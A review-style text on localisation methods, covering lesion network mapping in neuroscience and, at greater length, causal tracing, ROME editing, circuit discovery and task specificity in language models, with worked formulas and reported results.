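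The method's developers reply that they already knew about the bias towards hubs and correct for it by comparing lesions that cause a symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Fox and Shan Siddiqi re-analysed their data and again found networks specific to particular conditions. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that derives every network from the same table. František Váša, who was not involved in the critique, thinks the truth lies between the two positions. He also cites a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's difficulties after a stroke.

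The most informative reply so far is by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions around the brain 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' size, shape and overlap, and kept only those regions whose connection to the real lesions was stronger than the random placements would produce. A hub thus had to pass a higher bar than a poorly connected region. They obtained these results:

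| Lesions | Number | Regions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the relay that supplies it |
| Amnesia | 43 | Cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a structure involved in movement |
| Migraine | 11 | None |
| A mixture from ten datasets | 100 | None |
| Artificial lesions | 100 | None |

The mixed and artificial lesions had produced convincing maps before this correction, so the original criticism was sound. But the method can evidently find more than hubs, at least for some symptoms. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since eight of van den Heuvel's 78 maps differed from random ones. The migraine result came from only 11 lesions, too few to rule out a network specific to migraine.

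Passing the test is still a modest achievement. Lesions that cause visual deficits tend to lie in the visual system, and lesions clustered in one network will produce a map of that network. The amnesia and stuttering maps are more interesting because they came from more varied lesions, but they too show only which regions tend to be active at the same time as the damaged ones.

This limits how doctors can use the maps. Several trials use them to choose where to stimulate the brain, but *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* (Hirabayashi, 2026) points out that a correlation can't show which connections cause a symptom, or whether a treatment should excite or inhibit the target. The review proposes answering both questions in animals first, by switching particular cells and pathways on and off while recording behaviour and activity across the whole brain.

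## Locating and editing facts in language models

Researchers can change any weight in a language model and run it again, so they can test a claim about where the model stores a fact by editing it there. Doctors cannot do this with a memory in a patient's brain. Researchers have used such edits since 2022, but they disagree about what a successful edit proves.

### Causal tracing

In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They treated each fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in downtown) and an object (Seattle), and gave the model a prompt that contained only the subject and the relation. Their method, causal tracing, is a version of activation patching that scrambles the subject instead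 of swapping it for another. It takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store every hidden state, meaning the contents of the residual stream at one token after one layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens at the start. The model loses information about which landmark the prompt names and will probably give a wrong answer.
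3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but overwrite one hidden state with its value from the clean run and let the model compute the rest as usual.

The indirect effect (IE) of the restored state is the amount by which it raises the probability of the correct answer:

IE = P(correct answer in the restored run) − P(correct answer in the corrupted run)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced a similar prompt about the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the noise had a total effect of 0.922. Suppose that restoring one state raises the probability to 0.4. Its indirect effect is then 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399, or about 43% of the total effect. If restoring another state raises the probability only to 0.003, its indirect effect is 0.002, but that state could still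 matter in combination with others.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle", which the model splits into pieces) recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

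They then restored the output of one kind of component at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. In a further test, they restored a hidden state but held the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers now did little, while restoring one from a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Holding attention to its corrupted values made no such difference. The early states therefore seem to help because MLP blocks in the middle layers process them, so this test gives evidence about the order of events as well as their location.

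### ROME and the lookup hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used these results to propose a mechanism in which MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle blocks could hold any given fact equally well.

To test this they built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one MLP block as a lookup table. The block's second weight matrix, W, receives a list of numbers called a key, k, and produces another list called a value, v = Wk. On this hypothesis the key stands for the subject and the value for its properties. ROME inserts a new fact in three steps:

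1. It finds the subject's key, k*, by averaging the block's internal activity at the subject's last token over 50 short texts that end with the subject.
2. It searches for a value, v*, that would make the model give the new answer if the block produced it. The search also penalises values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

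The matrix C summarises the keys that arise in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by the change at k* multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). If this ratio is 0.05 for another subject, the output for that subject changes by a twentieth as much.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they had compiled. They counted how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, both for the original prompt and for rephrasings of it. They also counted how often the true answer still had the higher probability in prompts about similar subjects, whose answers the edit should not have changed. They compared ROME with other methods, including fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on the new statement.

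| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rephrasing | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine, the model described him as a physician in freely written text, but its description of another physicist did not change. Edits also generalised best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found its effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

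That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. ROME searches for a value that will change the model's answer and writes it into W, without ever reading the old fact out. Its success shows that the block can work as a lookup table, but the original fact might still have come from somewhere else. One of ROME's limitations gives the hypothesis some independent support. Changing the model's answer for the Space Needle's city does not change its answer for Seattle's most famous landmark, so changing both takes two edits. A table with one entry per subject would behave the same way.

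### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing on average, across many facts. Hase and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the two agreed for individual facts. They tested GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights, on 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly.

ROME edits layer 6 of this model, and its successor MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers nearby. Yet for many facts the tracing effect peaked well outside that range, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

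rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If tracing shows where to edit, then the facts with the largest tracing effects at layer 6 should be the easiest to rewrite there. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the scores they could predict from each kind of information:

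| Information used | Variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who knew the layer would therefore gain almost nothing by also tracing the fact.

These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the layer's predictive power may reflect how badly edits work in the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, a second dataset and other measures of success. Across the other editing methods and goals they tried, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

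They had chosen those goals to bring editing closer to tracing. The goals included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the wrong answer it had given when the subject was noisy. Tracing helped noticeably only with "fact forcing", in which they trained the model to give the correct answer even though the subject was noisy. This task has little practical use, but it has the same input and aim as causal tracing. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3 percentage points of extra variation, twice as much as it did anywhere else. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

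Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that tracing is used to find the states that carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing requires finding the best weights to change. These could easily be in different places, just as an editor or printer could correct a reporter's wrong figure before a newspaper is published.

Hase and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, an explanation for how an edit could work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer might override what five or ten others contribute. In that case many layers could store a given fact, and tracing would find the ones that actually do. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, though Hase and colleagues note that such flexibility would be surprising, since rearranging a transformer's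 layers usually ruins its performance.

None of this refutes causal tracing as a way to find where information flows. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also the best token for ROME to target. Their result covers only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

### Inferring a location from a successful edit

Many researchers propose a location for some behaviour, edit the model there, and treat a successful edit as evidence that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch found a case where this evidence looked excellent but the conclusion was wrong.

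They began with inference-time intervention, an existing method for making a model more truthful, and applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, the method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activity whether an answer is true. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their activity in the direction that separates true answers from false ones.

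Shifting those 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch also tried 16 different random sets of heads, which did much worse and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The selected heads therefore seem to be special.

The comparison had a flaw, though, because the method uses the same measurements to choose the heads and to design the edits. A head with a poor probe gets a poor edit, so the random heads may have failed only because nobody had found a good edit for them. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location:

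1. They paired true and false answers to the same questions and trained the model to make the true answer more probable relative to the false one, up to a set margin. This is a standard way to align a model, meaning to train it towards behaviour that people want.
2. They allowed the training to change each layer only by adding one adjustable term to the residual stream:

   new output = old output + (a · o) × Wb

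Here o is the activity of the layer's heads, and W contains the weights through which the heads write to the residual stream. Training sets two lists of numbers, a and b. The list b determines what the edit adds, and a determines how strongly the edit adds it for a given input. For every head not chosen for editing, b was fixed at zero.

The best edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same training applied to all the heads, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched the fully trained model, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, editing any one of about 200 heads in the model would work as well.

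A likely reason is that all the heads write into the same residual stream. If adding a certain pattern to the stream leads later layers to produce truthful answers, many different heads could supply it. The 6,560 pairs of answers in the training data determine what the edit adds, and the head is only the place where it is added. Similarly, someone could make the old radio play a different song by feeding in a signal at any of several points after the tuner, even though none of those points selects the station.

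The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds. Only b was restricted, not a, so an edit that wrote through one head could still respond to the activity of every head in its layer. Nineteen of the 24 heads also fell short, so heads are not interchangeable. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, which may be easier to influence from many places than the answer to one question about the Space Needle.

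Even so, the experiment shows that a successful edit supports a location only if equally well-designed edits elsewhere do worse. Meng and colleagues compared ROME across layers and tokens, which is better evidence than a single successful edit, but Hase and colleagues' high scores at nearly every layer weaken it. Some uses require more evidence. For example, someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would also have to know that the model can't become untruthful without changing those heads.

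### Three things "localised" can mean

A researcher who calls a fact localised may have any of these properties in mind:

| Property | Question | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Does a small set of parts hold the information, so that someone can read it from them? | Train a probe on their activity |
| Causal influence | Does changing the activity of a small set of parts change the answer? | Causal tracing or ablation |
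| Editability | Can someone change the fact by changing a small set of weights, without disturbing other facts? | ROME or restricted fine-tuning |

Evidence for one property is not automatically evidence for another. A probe may find information that the model never uses. A part that influences an answer may only pass on information from elsewhere. Editing a set of weights may easily change an answer because those weights can override the ones that originally produced it.

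The disputes over tracing and editing conflated these properties, and most of the claims made in them used "store" as a filler term. Meng and colleagues inferred storage from causal influence, then tested that inference by editing. Hase and colleagues showed that influence and editability can differ, but they too wrote about "where factual information is stored" when they meant where tracing effects were largest. Inference-time intervention used probes, which test storage, to choose where to influence the model, and Wang and Veitch showed that intervening on other heads had just as much influence.

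The practical literature still tends to link localisation with editing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers around first locating a behaviour (diagnosis) and then altering the model (treatment). *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses causal tracing to choose six neighbouring layers to edit in each model. This may work well, since six layers can easily include good ones to edit, but given Hase and colleagues' evidence, successful edits would not show that those layers hold the facts.

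### How far a traced location carries over

Causal tracing can give different locations for different models, and for different wordings of the same fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models. Most GPT and LLaMA models gave results similar to Meng and colleagues' original ones, with the largest effects in early MLP blocks. In Qwen models, attention in the earliest layers also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the MLP blocks.

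Another test of the Qwen models gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean hidden state, then severed one kind of component by returning it to its corrupted value. In one small Qwen model, severing the most important attention layer reduced the restored state's effect by 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. They suspected that information was bypassing the severed attention layer. When they blocked attention completely in five consecutive early layers, the model's internal predictions at the subject's last token contained far fewer words related to the subject.

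Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. The results fit another explanation equally well. Early attention may combine the pieces of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle", into a single representation that the MLP blocks then use to look up facts. Blocking attention would ruin recall in either case. Choe and colleagues write that it is still poorly understood how these models recall facts.

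*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can move the traced location of a fact by several layers. Tracing linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, and the last prompt poses a slightly different question from the others. But if the location depends on the wording, there may be no single layer that stores the fact.

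The same problem arises for general rules. Someone can write the rule for a circle's area as a formula, describe it in words or apply it to a circle of radius 3. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, traced these three forms of various rules in several models. Formulas and descriptions had their largest effects in earlier layers, while applications to particular cases had theirs in the middle layers. An edit confined to one place might therefore change the formula without changing the answers that depend on it.

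The layers with the largest tracing effects are sometimes also the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect and how well editing it worked was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. Two other localisation methods agreed with causal tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. These correlations are across layers, like Meng and colleagues' comparison, so even the high one is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts.

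### Facts planted in known weights

Researchers don't know for certain where an ordinary model stores its facts, so they can't directly check whether a localisation method has found the right place. Comparing it with another method only shows whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model learned them.

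The researchers randomly picked 1,200 people from PANORAMA, an existing dataset of fictional people with personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. Whenever the model trained on someone's details, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. Ordinary text, which made up much of the training data, could change all the weights.

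Boglioni and colleagues then tested unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model. To measure whether each method had concentrated its changes on the right weights, they used the chance that a random weight from the correct set would score higher than a random weight from outside it. A method that ignored location would get 0.5, and one with perfect localisation would get 1. For email addresses in the smaller of two models, the best existing method got 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that had been given the correct location, which got 0.915.

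The methods differed when the researchers tried to recover the addresses. They trained the edited models to answer questions about other fictional people, then asked each model 200 times for each supposedly forgotten address. Models edited with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses, which suggests that the other methods had partly hidden the addresses instead of erasing them. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method was just as resistant to recovery.

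Knowing where a model stores information may matter more for erasing it than for overriding it. The evidence is incomplete, because the method that used the location also used a different algorithm from the methods it was compared with. Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests the missing control, which is to confine that same algorithm to an equal number of random weights. In controlled tests, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*) found that confining changes to the correct region did not reliably improve unlearning, and that unlearning did not depend on changing one particular set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary facts may be less concentrated than the ones they planted.

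Localisation may be more useful for editing when it identifies a stage of the computation rather than any part that affects the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) distinguished the MLP blocks that look up facts about a subject from the later components that extract the requested fact. Causal tracing and similar methods can select both kinds, because both affect the answer. Guo and colleagues reasoned that editing only the extraction stage leaves the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it. They found that edits to the lookup stage were more robust. Their localisation worked better because they had a hypothesis about what the parts did.

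### Control without an explanation

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) shows how to keep the claims apart in practice. Its method uses patching to find the modules that influence a behaviour, and then uses a separate calculation to choose which weights inside them to change. The causal claim applies only to the modules, and the chosen weights are simply the ones the method may edit. The same care with the main results above gives different verdicts on location, control and mechanism:

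| Evidence | Where | Control | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | States at the subject's last token carry information about the answer | A poor guide to the best layer for a given fact | Middle MLP blocks seem to act on the subject before attention passes on the result |
| ROME | An edited block need not be where the old fact was | Strong, for single facts | A block can act as a lookup table |
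| Hase and colleagues' comparison | Tracing peaks differ from fact to fact | Many layers allow successful edits | One layer may override others, but this is untested |
| Wang and Veitch's edits | No support for the selected heads | Strong, from many places | Nothing about how the model normally produces true answers |
| Boglioni and colleagues' planted facts | Known in advance, and existing methods missed it | Knowing the location may make erasure last | Nothing |

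The last row is the clearest case of location without explanation. Boglioni and colleagues assigned randomly chosen weights to each email address, and could remove an address by changing its weights. But a list of those weights does not explain how they work together to produce the address.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar judgement about the field, calling localisation a useful starting point that cannot by itself show how a model computes or represents information. In the Space Needle example, the missing details include which features of the subject serve as the key, how an MLP block turns that key into information about Seattle, and how attention selects the city from everything else the model has learned about the building.

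## Whether different tasks use different parts of a language model

Researchers have looked for the parts of a language model involved in recalling a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. They have also looked for all the parts needed for a whole task, such as adding numbers or choosing the right form of a verb. If addition depends on parts that other tasks don't need, those parts are a good place to look for how the model adds. We would learn little about addition from a list of parts that every task depends on.

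### How researchers find and score a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers first draw the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and edges run from each node to the later ones that can use its output. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used a procedure that is now common. For verb agreement, it works like this:

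1. Write pairs of prompts that need different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" (the clean prompt) should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" (the corrupted prompt) with "is".
2. Choose a measure of success, m, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
3. Estimate how much each edge affects m. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so multiply the difference in activity between the two prompts by the rate at which m changes with that activity.
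4. Keep the edges with the largest estimates, such as the top 2.5%. These form the circuit.
5. Run the clean prompt again, but make every edge outside the circuit carry its activity from the corrupted prompt.

Faithfulness compares this last run with the two ordinary ones:

faithfulness = (m in the last run − m for the corrupted prompt) / (m for the clean prompt − m for the corrupted prompt)

If m is 4 for the clean prompt, −4 for the corrupted prompt and 3 in the last run, faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875.

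The circuit contains the parts that handle the difference between "key" and "keys". The edges outside it still carry whatever the two prompts have in common, which may include the information that a verb should come next, so a high score does not mean that the circuit could do the task alone.

### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, finding a circuit still took a lot of work by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the name that appeared once above the repeated name in 99.3% of such cases. One could get the right answer by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

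Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that directly affected the scores of the two names, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They identified 26 heads in seven classes. In outline, some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it stops a final group of heads from attending to "John". That group attends to "Mary" instead and copies that name to the output.

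The labels they gave the seven classes differ in how much they explain:

| Label | What it names | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | An operation: copying the name they attend to | Given a name, their weights put it among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name movers | An operation: lowering the score of the name they attend to | The same test with the sign reversed gave 98%, but their purpose is a guess |
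| S-inhibition heads | An effect: making name movers attend less to "John" (S stands for subject) | They send the position of the first "John" and, less importantly, its identity |
| Induction heads | An operation known from earlier work, continuing a repeated pattern | Here their output serves as a signal of position, by an unknown route |
| Duplicate-token heads | Mostly a place: they attend to the earlier copy of a token | They do the same with random tokens, but nobody checked how they detect the match |
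| Previous-token heads | A place: they attend to the token before | Their attention patterns |
| Backup name movers | A circumstance: they take over if someone removes the name movers | The eight heads behave in four different ways |

The circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. A smaller circuit reproduced about 97%, although it left out the backup and negative heads, which affect the answer. Choosing between the circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete one. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because removing every name mover reduced the preference by just 5%.

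They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond similarly when both lose the same heads. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal opened a gap between the two equal to 87% of the model's original preference. They also left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, even though the model can't do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are removed.

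The account led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, whereas adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Nobody could have predicted this from a list of 26 heads, but Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

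### Polysemantic parts and superposition

A label such as "name mover" describes what a head does in one kind of sentence, but the head may do something else in other text. Researchers call a part polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and pieces of computer code.

The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap. Overlapping patterns interfere with each other, but this does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Suppose two neurons represent three features like this:

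| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City names | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later parts of the model can detect a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the feature's number for that neuron and adding the results. When the text contains a date, the total is 1 for the date feature and −0.5 for each of the other features, so ignoring negative totals leaves only the date feature.

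If a researcher silences neuron 2, the network still detects city names, but dates and code produce identical activity. She might conclude that neuron 2 handles dates and code, although neuron 1 was also part of both patterns. If she silences neuron 1 instead, the network no longer detects city names, and the totals for dates and code fall from 1 to 0.75. A strict test would show damage to all three tasks, but a lenient one would show damage only to city names, which would make neuron 1 look specific to that task.

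Parts of a model can also compensate for each other, as GPT-2's backup heads do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) therefore treats a head's importance as depending on which other heads are present.

### Six tasks and their shared parts

Similar circuits are not enough to show that a model does two tasks in the same way. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a task about coloured objects shared 78% of its attention heads with the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium, but the tasks might share those heads only because every task needs them.

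Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether different tasks use different parts of a model, using six tasks in five models. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of parts that seemed to matter most. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons.

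They measured consistency as the share of a single example's circuit that the task's circuit covered. They measured specificity by comparing the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

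Circuits of heads and blocks were similar across examples, but removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks but shared very few neurons across examples.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks combined. One of the shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to words relevant to the task.

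A small difference in damage could be misleading if removing either circuit left the model guessing. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by removing only the parts that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Removing these parts usually damaged other tasks about as much as the task they came from. Addition was an exception. Without the parts exclusive to its circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks, so even large components can be fairly specific to a task.

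The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to estimate importance. For the same task, the two methods gave circuits of heads and blocks that overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The main method gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. The second method also gave a larger difference in damage for heads and blocks, at 5.4 points. Differences between published circuits for two tasks might therefore reflect the methods more than the tasks.

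### Language, arithmetic and other domains

Brain research suggests that people use largely separate regions for language and arithmetic. Circuit researchers have tested whether language models also separate tasks this way by checking how well the circuit for one task performs another. They keep the edges of the circuit for task B, run task A, and calculate faithfulness as before. They call the result cross-task faithfulness.

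Testing whether one task's circuit can perform another task can give a different answer from counting the edges the two circuits share. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five that use language for reasoning or recalling facts. In five models, the circuits for form overlapped little with one another or with the circuits for the other tasks. But they performed each other's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and factual tasks. A few shared edges may account for much of the circuits' performance, in which case counting all edges equally would hide the similarity.

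Kisako and colleagues designed their ten tasks to separate what the model had to do from how the prompt was worded. In one task, the model had to solve "2 * 1 + 3 =", and in another it had to solve the same sum written in words. In a third, it was given the same symbols as in the first but only had to spell them out. The circuits for the two sums were similar to each other and different from the circuit for spelling out, so the circuits depended more on what the model had to do than on the symbols in the prompt.

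Arithmetic circuits also did poorly on language tasks, and language circuits did poorly on arithmetic. This held even for two tasks that both required working out a structure. One was to find which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to find the head word of the lowest phrase in a short sentence. Surprisingly, the circuit for finding the first part to calculate was poor at doing whole sums, and circuits for whole sums were poor at finding that part. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't calculate step by step as people do. Comparing only language with arithmetic would not have given this hint about the algorithm.

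The number of edges kept in each circuit affects how separate the tasks appear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out could also do sums reasonably well when it included the top 2.5% of edges. In Qwen3-8B, the separation was clearer when each circuit included only as many edges as its task needed for a faithfulness of 0.85. Some apparent sharing may therefore come from edges that a task doesn't need.

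In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They grouped 46 tasks into four domains, language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, because each depends on a different network in the human brain. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

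Shared vocabulary could explain some of this, since tasks about people all use words for people. To test this, Han and colleagues analysed GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These results agree with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons are more specific than blocks. But at an overlap of 12.9%, two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Han and colleagues call the organisation modular, which is reasonable as a description of which neurons matter, but they have not shown that the neurons in a domain share an operation.

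### Heads that seemed specific to one relation

A language model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the preceding sentence is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." In 2025 Jingcheng Niu and colleagues found attention heads whose removal reduced this effect. They concluded that different relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, largely depended on different heads.

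In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B for 19 relations in four families. They chose a set of 80 of the model's 1,024 heads for each relation, and one more set of 80 by searching all the relations together. They measured recovery by dividing the improvement from removing the heads by the harm the distracting sentence had done, so a score of 1 means the removal exactly cancelled the harm.

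| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by searching all relations together | 1.46 |
| Found for the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Found for the relation's family | 1.31 |
| Found for the family, leaving out the all-relation heads | 0.96 |
| Rarely found in any search | 0.08 |

On average, the all-relation heads worked at least as well as heads chosen for the relation itself, and they did less harm to the model's ordinary answers. A single relation's set shared an average of about 33 heads with the all-relation set, compared with about six expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 all-relation heads turned up in at least one of the searches for a single relation, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them.

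However, heads found for one relation worked best on that relation, next best on others in its family and worst elsewhere. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of general and specialised heads. They add that removing heads does not show how the model settles the competition between "Tokyo" and "Beijing". The scores above 1 support this caution, because removing the heads did more than undo the distraction.

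### The same facts with a different task

Two tasks usually differ in their content as well as in what the model has to do, so a part of the model might respond differently just because the text is different. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett avoided this problem by holding the facts fixed. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. The model had to say whether the first two links were both present under one instruction, and whether the third was present under another.

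Mohapatra and Bassett slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured how later parts of the model responded. In all five models, the pattern of these effects depended on the instruction. In the smallest model, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's effect on a later head and almost eliminated its effect on another.

The researchers also changed the task in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference in early activity between prompts that asked about fact 1 and prompts that asked about fact 2. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it answer about fact 2, even though the prompt still asked about fact 1. Counting the reverse change too, this worked on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes never altered an answer. In one late head that had responded mainly to fact 1, the share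 of the response that came from fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen.

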